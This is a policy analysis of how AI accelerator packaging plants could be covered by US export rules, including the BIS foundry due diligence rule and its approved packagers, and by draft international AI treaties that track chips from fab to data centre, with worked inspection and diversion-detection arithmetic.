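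For now, most of the new chips depend on HBM indirectly, because Nvidia and Cerebras are promoting systems that pair them with ordinary GPUs, which use HBM. Inspectors who tracked only HBM would underestimate the computing power of a data centre with these combined systems, but would still know that it existed. They could miss a data centre that used only Cerebras systems or graphics cards.

### What an agreement would count as an AI chip

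A commentary on one draft treaty suggests that inspectors could recognise today's AI chips by signs such as large HBM capacity and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, though it acknowledges that designs will change. If an agreement covered only chips with large HBM capacity, it would exclude Groq's and Cerebras's chips and the original Rubin CPX.

A fixed minimum of HBM would also be hard to set. *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) reported in August that the memory shortage had led Nvidia to test versions of its next large GPU with much less HBM. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*, one had as little as 192 gigabytes, which is less than the current Rubin GPU has. If designers will cut memory to save money, they could also cut it to stay below a legal limit.

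An agreement could instead define an AI chip by its computing power or number of transistors, as American export rules partly do. That could cover all three designs, but a minimum computing power per chip might exclude Groq 3, which is much less powerful than a large GPU. A rack of 256 Groq 3 chips can do about 315 quadrillion operations a second at eight-bit precision. If Rubin CPX runs half as fast at eight bits as at four, which is typical, 21 Rubin CPX chips would match the rack. The definition would therefore have to cover chips meant to work in large groups, and inspectors would have to add up computing power as well as count chips.

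The definition also determines which plants inspectors have to visit. If only chips with HBM counted, inspectors could concentrate on TSMC, its contract packagers and Intel, and no plant in Vietnam or India would yet need regular visits. A definition based on computing power could cover any plant that can mount a large die by flip-chip. Intel's plant in Ho Chi Minh City already packages computer processors, and Tata plans a flip-chip line in Assam. TF-AMD, the Chinese-controlled venture in Penang, may be the hardest case, because its owner's former AMD plants already package graphics processors. It might be able to assemble an accelerator with graphics memory without buying HBM or fab-like tools, which are the purchases most likely to alert inspectors.

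Tracking memory shipments would help less with such a chip. Each Rubin CPX would have used as much GDDR7 as eight 16-gigabyte gaming cards, so a secret batch of 10,000 would have needed only as much as 80,000 cards, a small amount in a market of millions. Groq's and Cerebras's chips use SRAM, which is part of the processor, so there are no separate memory shipments to track.

The processor dies are easier to trace because only a few companies can make advanced ones. An agreement could require fabs to report each wafer of a covered design and the plant that receives it. Inspectors could then visit only those plants, which would spare most of the assembly industry in Malaysia, Vietnam and India. But inspectors would also have to examine chip designs at the fabs, where AI chips are only a small part of the advanced output. And they would have to decide whether to count powerful gaming chips.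 Including those would add millions of products, most of them unrelated to training AI.

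## The US export rule that relies on approved packagers

The United States already gives packaging companies a formal role in deciding whether a chip counts as an AI chip. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, issued what the industry calls the foundry due diligence rule. Under this rule, a fab can rely on a statement from one of 24 approved packagers about what went into a finished package. The rule is the closest precedent for monitoring chip production at the packaging stage, though BIS wrote it to keep AI chips away from China, not to count them.

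### How a fab can make AI dies without knowing it

A foundry may never see the finished products that contain its dies. In October 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI accelerator and found a processor die from TSMC, although US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei. CSIS later reported, citing officials, that TSMC had made more than two million such dies.

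BIS had tried to prevent this in 2023 by telling foundries to treat a chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why the warning sign failed. Some chips with fewer transistors were powerful enough to need a licence, and foundries had no guidance on those. A customer could also order a die just below the limit and pay another company to build it into a more powerful package.

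Foundries often couldn't investigate further because their contracts could forbid them from studying a customer's design files. Even with the files, a chip's performance is hard to judge. BIS therefore chose two facts that are easier to check: the manufacturing process, which the foundry knows, and the number of transistors in the package, which the foundry and packager can work out together.

### The presumption and the ways to overcome it

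The rule covers logic dies made with a 16/14-nanometre process or finer, which includes most modern phone and computer processors. A fab or packager that exports such a die, or transfers it within a foreign country, must first presume that the die is a controlled AI chip meant for a data centre.

BIS defines a controlled AI chip mainly by its computing power. It multiplies the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip qualifies with a score of at least 4,800, which is equivalent to 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. Chips with more computing power per square millimetre can qualify with scores as low as 1,600. Groq 3 would score about 9,800, so this definition covers it even though it has no HBM.

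A fab or packager can overcome the presumption in three ways:

1. **The designer vouches for the chip.** BIS accepts a datasheet from any of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. It also accepts one from an "authorised" designer, which isn't on the list but has its headquarters in Taiwan or certain friendly countries, has no parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo, and agrees to extra reporting.
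2. **The fab packages the chip itself**, outside the embargoed countries, and attests that the package is below a transistor limit.
3. **An approved packager packages the chip** and attests to the same thing.

The limit depends on the date and on whether the package contains HBM. The table shows it in billions of transistors.

| Year of shipment | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
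| 2025 and 2026 | 30 | 30 |
| 2027 | 30 | 35 |
| 2028 | 30 | Not stated |
| 2029 onwards | 30 | 40 |

HBM makes no difference to the transistor limit until January 2027. From then on, the limit is slightly higher for chips without HBM, presumably because ordinary processors are growing too. The rule's text gives the higher limit of 35 billion transistors only for 2027, but BIS probably meant it to last through 2028. That limit is still too low for a large AI chip. At 140 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, even a die of 300 square millimetres holds 42 billion.

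### What an approved packager attests

The packager attests to the number of transistors in the final package. Where the higher limits apply, it also attests that the package contains no high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It doesn't have to measure the chip's performance or find out who will use it.

The fab or packager estimates a chip's transistor count by multiplying each die's area by the highest density its manufacturing process allows, then adding up the results for all the advanced logic dies in the package. This usually overestimates the count, so a chip that passes is safely below the limit. In a close case, the company can use design software to estimate the count from the chip's layout file, if the customer shares it.

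The packager's statement is useful because the packager sees how many dies go into each package and can measure their area. But it relies on someone else, usually the fab, to tell it which process made each die, so the statement is only partly independent.

### One die at two packagers

Suppose a small Indian company designs a 180-square-millimetre die for TSMC's 5-nanometre process. The calculation gives 25.2 billion transistors. The company isn't an approved designer and hasn't agreed to the reporting that would make it an authorised one, so its datasheet doesn't count.

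If TSMC sends the die to Amkor's plant in Bac Ninh, Amkor can attest that the package will hold one die and fewer than 30 billion transistors. TSMC can then ship to Vietnam without an AI chip licence. If the designer has asked Amkor to put two dies in each package, the total is 50.4 billion transistors, so Amkor can't make that statement and TSMC needs a licence.

Suppose TSMC sends the same die to Hana Micron, which has plants in the same province but isn't on the list. Even if Hana Micron puts one die in each package and reports this accurately, its statement has no legal effect. TSMC must still treat the die as an AI chip and get a licence before shipping it. Instead of getting a licence, TSMC could package the die itself, choose an approved packager or persuade the designer to accept the reporting.

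If TSMC sent the die to Tata's plant in Assam instead, it would still have to presume that the die was an AI chip, but the United States doesn't currently require a licence for AI chips simply because they are going to India. The approved list therefore matters less there than in Vietnam or Malaysia. The rule would affect Tata later if it shipped the finished chips to either country, because packagers must make the same presumption as fabs.

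Real accelerators far exceed the limits, so no packager can truthfully attest that they fall below them. Fabs can instead use a licence exception for manufacturing, which BIS kept when it revised its rules in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. Under its 2025 terms, the exception lets a fab send AI dies from approved or authorised designers to a private company for production, provided that neither the company nor its parent is based in an embargoed country. The exception could cover Intel in Penang but not TF-AMD, which is Chinese-controlled. It also gives Washington less leverage over an American-owned accelerator plant in Vietnam than the general licence requirement suggests.

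### What BIS learns

The rule requires regular reports to BIS from fabs, because only a few companies can make advanced dies. Packagers don't have to send BIS their attestations. Every three months, a fab must list the AI chips it sold to each authorised designer, with product names and quantities. It also completes a 21-question form about the customer. Some of the questions are meant to identify shell companies, such as whether the customer lacks a website, wants more chips than a firm of its size should need or is paying too much.

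Fabs don't have to report sales to approved designers, which include Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the main users of CoWoS. The reports therefore leave out nearly all the accelerators that inspectors would want to count. They are also brief. BIS expected the rule's new requests and reports to add 1,704 submissions a year and take companies a total of 385 hours, or about 14 minutes per submission.

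### Who is on the list

BIS's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740* (2025) names the approved packagers without giving their countries or plants. By home country, they are:

| Home country | Number | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 9 | Ardentec, ASE, Giga Solution, Micro Silicon Electronics, Powertech, Raytek, Sigurd, TSMC, UMC |
| South Korea | 6 | Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, Samsung, SFA Semicon, Steco |
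| United States | 5 | Amkor, GlobalFoundries, IBM, Intel, QP Technologies |
| Japan | 1 | Shinko Electric |
| Malaysia | 1 | KESM |
| Thailand | 1 | Fabrinet (registered in the Cayman Islands) |
| Brazil | 1 | HT Micron |

At least four of these companies have assembly or test plants in Malaysia. Intel and ASE have plants in Penang, Amkor has an older one near Kuala Lumpur, and KESM mainly does burn-in and testing. Amkor and Intel also have plants in Vietnam. None of the 24 owns any of India's main packaging projects. Micron is an approved designer but not an approved packager. This doesn't affect its Sanand plant, because the presumption covers logic chips and the plant handles memory.

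Approval seems to apply to the whole company. An applicant must give BIS the address of every site, but the published list doesn't limit approval to particular plants. ASE's newest building in Penang would therefore have the same status as its main plants in Taiwan. It is less clear whether ASE's approval covers its subsidiary SPIL, which the list doesn't name.

The rule also leaves a gap on location, because a fab that packages its own chips must do so outside the embargoed countries, but an approved packager doesn't have to. Under a literal reading, a statement from Amkor's plant in Shanghai would satisfy the rule. BIS may not have intended this, and other export controls could still block the shipment. To be useful to inspectors, approval would have to apply to each building, because a company's good record elsewhere doesn't show what one plant is making.

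### How Tata could join

A new packager applies to BIS by email. It must have packaged or tested chips already or have credible plans to do so, and it can't have its headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country. The second condition excludes TF-AMD and Unisem, whose parents are Chinese, but not Tata.

In its application, Tata would have to describe its owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, list the advanced chips it expected to handle, show how it would keep records and agree to on-site reviews by American officials. A committee from several US agencies would then consider Tata's compliance record, its business relationships and India's export controls. India's membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement should help, and so should Tata's agreement with Intel, which is on both approved lists. If refused, Tata could apply again.

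Few packagers, if any, seem to have joined this way. The list had the same 24 names in June 2025 as at the start, and ETNews still reported 24 in November 2026. BIS chose the original companies after checking public and other information available to the government. They didn't have to apply, so the rule doesn't show that they ever agreed to the on-site reviews it requires of newcomers.

### Changes since January 2025

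The rule originally worked alongside the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to send AI chips almost anywhere. BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The presumption is still in place, but it now has much less effect in countries such as India.

Authorised designers originally had until 13 April 2026 to apply for full approval. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December, partly because BIS needed more time to process applications. Kevin Wolf, a former BIS official, told S&P Global that the extension preserved the status quo for designers in allied countries. A company that applies on the last day will keep its authorised status for another 180 days, until the end of June 2027.

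The biggest change for packagers came in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. BIS stopped accepting transistor-count attestations from fabs or packagers for chips from designers in many countries. ETNews reports that the change affects any designer with its base or ultimate parent in China, Russia or another country on three American lists of concern. It also affects designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Unless BIS approves these designers, the fab must treat their chips as AI chips.

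A Malaysian start-up therefore can't rely on a packager's statement, even if ASE packages its chip in Taiwan. Neither can a Vietnamese designer, because Vietnam is on one of the three lists. Three of the approved packagers are based in Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. BIS accepts their statements about chips designed elsewhere, but not about chips designed by local companies.

According to ETNews, the rule was meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips divided into pieces below the transistor limit. Even an honest packager might not be able to prevent this. If a designer spread an AI system across many packages of 29 billion transistors each, much as Groq combines weaker chips in its racks, the packager could truthfully attest that each package was below the limit.

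There is little public evidence of how BIS enforces the packagers' part of the rule. The best-known investigation, into the TSMC dies that reached Huawei, concerns chips made before the rule existed. There is no public case against an approved packager, which could mean either that packagers are careful or that officials rarely check.

### Packagers as witnesses

The rule shows that packagers can supply technical evidence about chips without revealing their trade secrets. The approximate transistor count is especially useful because an inspector could redo much of the estimate by measuring the dies before the packager attaches the lid. The fab's records could then confirm which process it used.

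An approved packager attests that a chip is too small to be a concern, but no one has to attest to how many large chips the packager made, so these attestations don't provide a count of AI chips. To use packagers to verify an AI agreement, governments would have to require reports on chips that exceed the limit, including chips from Nvidia and the other approved designers.

BIS also relies mainly on companies' own statements. A packager has a commercial reason to please the designer, although it could lose its approved status for a false statement. In January, BIS began considering licences to export some AI chips to China, but an independent laboratory in the United States must first test the chips to verify their performance (BIS, 2026). The US government evidently thinks a company's own statement is not enough for such sales, and a rival government would have at least as much reason to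 want tests.

The rule applies to foreign plants because advanced chipmaking depends on American technology, which lets the United States claim jurisdiction over chips made abroad. TSMC has to comply even though Taiwan signed no treaty, so BIS avoided long negotiations with host countries. This approach wouldn't work for a mutual agreement with China because Chinese-owned packagers can't join the list, the reports go only to BIS, and Chinese officials have no way to check American-owned plants. Malaysia or Vietnam could also object to American officials inspecting a plant on its soil, whatever the plant's owner had promised BIS.

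## Proposals to monitor packaging plants under an AI agreement

Unlike the American export rule, several proposals for an international agreement would count new AI chips, and most would track the chips from production to a monitored data centre. The proposals cover fabs and data centres in much more detail than packaging plants, so an inspector's work at a packaging plant has to be inferred from the proposals and from nuclear practice.

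### What the proposals ask for

The most detailed rules are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. Under Article VI, monitoring would start at the fab and extend to HBM production, packaging, testing and assembly. An international technical body would follow each new AI chip until its owner installed it in a declared data centre. The draft leaves the list of plants and the inspection methods to an annex that negotiators would have to write.

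If the technical body couldn't track the AI chips at a plant, the plant would have to stop making them until the body could track them. The coalition's executive council could also cap annual production so that members could replace ageing chips but not build up a stockpile. A cap would weaken the commercial case for new packaging plants, since existing plants might already have enough capacity to reach it.

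In their notes on Article VI, Scher and colleagues suggest that monitoring start with HBM, processor dies and the later steps, including packaging, and with key inputs such as the lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. They think the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor and would be hard to copy in secret. If monitoring proved infeasible, they would consider banning new AI chips, although the world would then lose their benefits.

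*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier catalogue of methods by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, estimates how soon each method could be ready. They think inspectors could start monitoring fabs in less than a year. They are less confident about tracking raw materials and component parts, which they expect to take one to three years. They also want plants in the key parts of the supply chain to be registered with a central body, after a study to identify bottlenecks. Such a study would probably lead to accelerator packaging plants being registered.

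*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, led by researchers at Oxford University, says that hardware would ideally be checked at every important point in the supply chain, with a chain of custody between those points. It leaves the details of chip production to other writers, but warns that TSMC, Nvidia and their home governments would strongly resist any inspection that could reveal trade secrets.

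Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains how inspectors could catch a fab owner who cheats by under-reporting output, installing undeclared machines or building a second fab in secret. Instruments on the machines and checks on material purchases would help expose under-reporting. Inspectors could look for undeclared machines by comparing the building with its declared layout. To find a secret fab, they would need satellites, suppliers' sales records and the right to visit suspicious sites at short notice. Most of these methods would also work for packaging, but satellites would help less because a packaging line can fit inside an ordinary assembly plant.

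Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Six include tracking chip production, three include fab inspections and two include production caps. The comparison has no separate category for inspecting packaging plants, although their argument that tracking is feasible relies on packaging being concentrated. They conclude that the supply chain is "unlikely to disperse in the coming years". They do not examine legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, but acknowledge that these could prevent monitoring before any technical limit does.

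As a last resort, Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production of new chips, which would work even if packaging had spread widely. If fabs stopped making AI dies, packaging plants everywhere would have none left to package once they had used up their stocks. Tracking every chip while production continues is harder, because inspectors need access to each plant that handles the chips.

### A month's accounts at one plant

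Before the first count, the plant's owner would declare its floor plan, machines and capacity, and inspectors would check them against the building. Each month, the inspectors would then check that the plant's opening stock plus its deliveries equaled the total it shipped, scrapped and still had at the end.

Suppose a plant processes 10,000 interposer wafers a month and each wafer has room for 16 packages. Each package holds two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, like Nvidia's B200. These are round numbers for illustration. The table shows a month in which stocks stayed the same, 2 per cent of the packages failed and another 1 per cent disappeared.

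| | Packages | Processor dies | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 160,000 | 320,000 | 1,280,000 |
| Working and shipped | 155,200 | 310,400 | 1,241,600 |
| Failed and kept as scrap | 3,200 | 6,400 | 25,600 |
| Unexplained | 1,600 | 3,200 | 12,800 |

In the bottom row, the missing dies and stacks are in the same proportion as in a finished package, so someone probably removed whole accelerators. If only HBM were missing, inspectors would suspect that someone was sending loose memory to another plant. If all the columns balanced but the plant had used far more solder and resin than its output required, it might be packaging undeclared parts.

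Inspectors could get delivery figures from the fab and the memory makers instead of relying on the plant's own records. They could also read the counters on the bonding machines. At ten parts per package, the machines should have placed 1.6 million parts that month. The final test would show how powerful each package was, which matters because the draft treaty sets its limits in computing power.

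The plant could hide this theft by recording the 1,600 good packages as scrap and claiming to have crushed them. Article V of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would make this harder. It treats a defective chip as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction, and it bans salvaging parts without permission. The plant would therefore have to keep 4,800 rejects for inspectors to see, though it would have only 3,200. It might make up the difference with dummies, so inspectors would need to test a sample of the rejects as well as count them.

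Harack and colleagues describe a cryptographic tool that could let the plant's owner disclose less about its failures. Each day the plant would put its production log through a one-way calculation and give inspectors only the resulting short code. The inspectors couldn't read the log from the code, but they could later ask for a few entries at random and confirm that nobody had changed them. The monthly scrap total would still reveal the average failure rate, so the owner would also need assurance that inspectors wouldn't share it with competitors.

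### Why one per cent is a large loss

Outside monitored facilities, the draft treaty prohibits any cluster of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. The H100 is an older Nvidia accelerator, and 16 of them have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Five of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, at 288 gigabytes each, would exceed the memory limit.

Even if each of the 1,600 missing packages were only as powerful as an H100, they would be enough for 100 clusters of 16. A B200 does about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so 1,600 B200s would equal about 3,600 H100s.

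The draft treaty's main rule bans training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. By the draft's calculation, 16 H100s would take two years to do that many. With 1,600 H100s it would take about a week, if the owner could connect them efficiently.

Inspectors would also struggle to find the missing chips afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually detect a data centre with the power of about 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide it, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. Thieves taking 1 per cent of B200s would need nearly three months to reach that level. They could also divide the chips among several sites, since a cluster of 100 H100s can fit in a 12-metre container.

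Koopmanschap and Barten argue that chip tracking doesn't fundamentally break down as the permitted cluster size falls, because inspectors follow each chip individually. That is true only if inspectors investigate every missing chip. If they only check that a plant's totals agree to within 1 per cent, enough chips could go missing unnoticed to build a cluster above a low limit. Packaging plants therefore need to record a serial number for each package and link it to the dies and memory inside.

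### One plant, five plants or twenty

Suppose that the same 10,000 wafers a month were divided equally among several plants. The table shows how the inspectors' job would change.

| | One plant | Five plants | Twenty plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages a month at each plant | 160,000 | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| Inspectors needed in all | 30 | 110 | 410 |
| Packages to trace in all | 230 | 225 | 220 |
| Typical random error in the combined total | 100 | 224 | 447 |
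| Systematic error in the combined total | 100 | 500 | 2,000 |

The inspector numbers are based on every plant, whatever its size, having four posts to staff around the clock, such as the gates, the production line and the scrap store. Each post takes about five people once shifts and leave are included, and one more inspector is added for every 1,000 wafers a month. A single plant would need 30 inspectors, the same number as the United States and the Soviet Union could each station at the other's missile plant. Twenty plants with the same total output would need nearly 14 times as many.

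The agency could save staff by using cameras and seals between visits, as nuclear inspectors do. A full inventory at a large nuclear site can take up to 10 inspectors 7 to 14 days, according to an IAEA description cited by Baker. A yearly inventory of that size at twenty packaging plants would take at most 2,800 inspector-days, or a year's work for about 14 people. But a 1 per cent loss that the cameras missed could grow to 19,200 packages before the next inventory.

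Tracing packages hardly gets harder as the plants multiply. Baker gives a formula for how many items inspectors must check at random to have a good chance of finding a violation. For a single round of checks, it is

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N),

where N is the number of items on record, M is the number that are missing and p is the desired chance of finding at least one of them. Suppose that the plant's records list all 1,600 missing packages as safely delivered. With N at 160,000 and p at 90 per cent, inspectors would have to trace 230 packages. If there were twenty plants and one of them had lost all 1,600, a fifth of its output would be missing. Inspectors would then need to trace only 11 packages there, but since they wouldn't know which plant was cheating, they would have to trace 11 at each, or 220 in all.

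The last two rows of the table cover accounting errors, assuming that each plant's monthly balance is wrong by about 100 packages. Random errors are as likely to be too high as too low, so they partly cancel out, and the combined error grows only with the square root of the number of plants. Systematic errors are all in the same direction, so they add up. For example, every plant might use up packages when setting up its machines without recording them. With twenty plants, such losses would come to 2,000 packages a month, more than the 1,600 stolen in the example.

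A fixed error of 100 packages is probably too high for a small plant, which has less unfinished work to miscount. If errors were proportional to output, the systematic error would be 100 packages in all three cases, and the random error would shrink as the number of plants grew. Actual errors are likely to fall between these two assumptions, because set-up losses depend little on a plant's size, but a badly calibrated counter makes more mistakes at a busier plant.

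A longer monitoring period makes theft easier to distinguish from random errors, but not from systematic ones. Over a year, the typical random error across twenty plants would grow to about 1,550 packages, so a theft of 19,200 packages would stand out. The systematic error would grow to 24,000 packages, which could still hide the theft. To find the cause of a discrepancy, inspectors could send a batch they had already counted through each plant and see how many packages the plant's records missed.

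The inspectors would also need to combine the plants' accounts. If they ignored any discrepancy below 200 packages a month at a single plant, a government that controlled all twenty plants could take just under 200 from each, or nearly 4,000 in total, without prompting an investigation. That loss would be obvious in the combined accounts, where the typical random error is 447 packages. But the inspectors could calculate the total only if every host country let them pool the figures.

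High failure rates at new plants would probably cause more trouble than counting errors. A plant with a pass rate of 80 per cent would scrap 32,000 packages out of 160,000, ten times as many as in the example. If it removed 1,600 good packages and put dummies in its scrap store in their place, inspectors would have to test 48 rejects to have a 90 per cent chance of finding a dummy. At a pass rate of 98 per cent, they would have to test only six. Both numbers are manageable, but testing a damaged package to show that it is real takes more work than reading its serial number.

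Monthly visits to twenty packaging plants would take 240 inspections a year, compared with the roughly 2,900 nuclear inspections the IAEA carried out each year in 2019 and 2020, according to Baker. The cost of inspectors is therefore a weak objection to monitoring dispersed plants. Getting several governments to admit inspectors, and making sure that no plant is missing from the list, would be much harder than paying for the visits.

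### A new plant inside or outside the agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would give the coalition some control over the number of packaging plants. Its definition of AI chip manufacturing equipment includes machines for testing, assembling and packaging AI chips. A member could buy these machines from another member only if the executive council, initially the United States and China, agreed unanimously that the risk of diversion or withdrawal was acceptable.

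Under that rule, China could block the $2.7 billion of equipment that Intel plans to install in Penang, and the United States could block an accelerator line at TF-AMD nearby. The vetoes would slow the spread of packaging but would also make the treaty less attractive to countries that want a packaging industry. Malaysia would have no vote on the council, so it might ask for a guarantee that inspected plants could keep expanding.

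If Malaysia joined the agreement, inspectors could treat a new plant there like any other, checking its layout before it opened, adding it to the monthly accounts and halting its AI work if the owner refused access. Plants in Taiwan would need a special arrangement, for which Scher and colleagues cite a precedent in nuclear inspection. The IAEA monitors Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

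If the country hosting a packaging plant stayed out of the agreement, members would normally refuse to send it AI chips or the machines to make them. Inspectors would have no right to enter the plant, but they also wouldn't have to separate illegal shipments from legal ones, because any delivery of AI dies from a member would be suspicious. The plant could still operate if it had bought its machines before the agreement began and could get dies and memory from stockpiles, smugglers or other non-members.

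The draft puts further pressure on countries to join by requiring members to get permission before they send non-members any advanced chips, not only AI chips. It defines "advanced" as made on a 28-nanometre process or finer, which would probably cover much of the memory that Micron sends to its plant in Gujarat for packaging. If India refused to join, it could lose a large part of its new packaging industry, even though none of its plants is known to make accelerators. India might see this as coercion, since it has rejected nuclear rules that it considered discriminatory.

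### Whether shipments would reveal a new plant

A packaging plant can't make accelerators on its own, which is the best reply to worries about dispersal. The plant needs processor dies from one of a few advanced fabs and HBM from one of three companies. Inspectors could find a new plant if they knew where those suppliers sent their products.

This should work well for a plant of any size. A line handling 1,000 wafers a month, with the same packages as before, would need 32,000 processor dies and 128,000 HBM stacks a month. If TSMC's CoWoS lines can package about 18 million large accelerators in 2026, and each takes eight stacks, they need about 12 million stacks a month. The smaller line would need about 1 per cent of that. A memory maker would notice a customer that large and would want to know who was paying.

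A small leak from an existing plant would be harder to detect. The 12,800 stacks in the missing packages are only about 0.1 per cent of the monthly flow. The memory maker's records wouldn't show a problem, because it delivered those stacks to a declared plant. They also wouldn't show one if a declared plant wrote off good dies and memory as damaged and sent them to a secret plant. Tracking shipments can therefore replace inspections only at plants that receive no parts.

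Stockpiles are another weakness. A country that had stored dies and HBM before the agreement could package them later without any new deliveries. The two million or more TSMC dies that reached Huawei, for example, would be enough for about a million accelerators with two dies each. Inspectors would have to ask for past sales records and compare them with the number of chips already in use. The draft treaty would require members to declare their existing large clusters within 120 days, but they wouldn't have to declare unpackaged parts unless the annexes required it.

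Tracking shipments also fails when one country controls every stage of production. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has its own emerging AI chip supply chain. If Chinese fabs and memory makers supplied a Chinese packaging plant, no foreign company would have records of the deliveries. American officials would need inspectors at the Chinese fabs or good intelligence about them. China would want the same in the United States as more American plants packaged American-made dies. For chips without HBM, inspectors could track only the dies.

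The history of nuclear inspections suggests that undeclared plants are the greater danger. Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. The serious failures involved facilities that states had kept secret. The IAEA investigated such facilities in four states, in three of them mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies. A chip agency would probably depend on similar tips, and it would need the right to visit suspected plants quickly.

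### What packaging inspections add

Fabs are the safer place to monitor if packaging spreads. They are extremely expensive and hard to hide, and all AI chips, including those without HBM, need processor dies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the number of facilities that make cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20.

But a count of wafers at the fab is a poor guide to the number of accelerators. About 60 dies of the B200's size fit on a wafer. If 40 to 70 per cent of them work, as Epoch AI assumes, the 320,000 good dies in the example could come from between 7,600 and 13,300 wafers. Inspectors could narrow that range by studying the fab's test results, but these are among the secrets its owner most wants to protect.

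A fab also has much more scrap in which to hide good parts. At a yield of 55 per cent, it would throw away about 260,000 dies to get 320,000 good ones, and an owner could hide 3,200 diverted dies in that scrap. To divert the same number at the packaging plant, the owner would have to explain the loss of 1,600 packages when only 3,200 had failed. Packaging inspections are more precise because the packager receives parts that have already passed a test and can't afford to waste many of them.

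The HBM makers' records can show that a packager received more memory than its declared output required, but not what it did with the surplus. Inspectors at the plant could find out whether the extra stacks were in storage, scrapped or missing.

The packaging plant is also the first place where inspectors can record a single serial number for an accelerator and use it to track the accelerator to a data centre. They could have the plant add security hardware too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a tamper-proof enclosure that technicians could fit after the chip leaves the fab. The enclosure would include a second processor to monitor what the accelerator does.

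Inspectors at a packaging plant couldn't prove that the accelerator itself had no hidden features. Harack and colleagues know of no way to examine all of an advanced chip's circuits without destroying it. An agreement that relied on security features built into the processor would therefore need some control over the processor's design and its production at the fab, even if inspectors carefully counted the finished packages.
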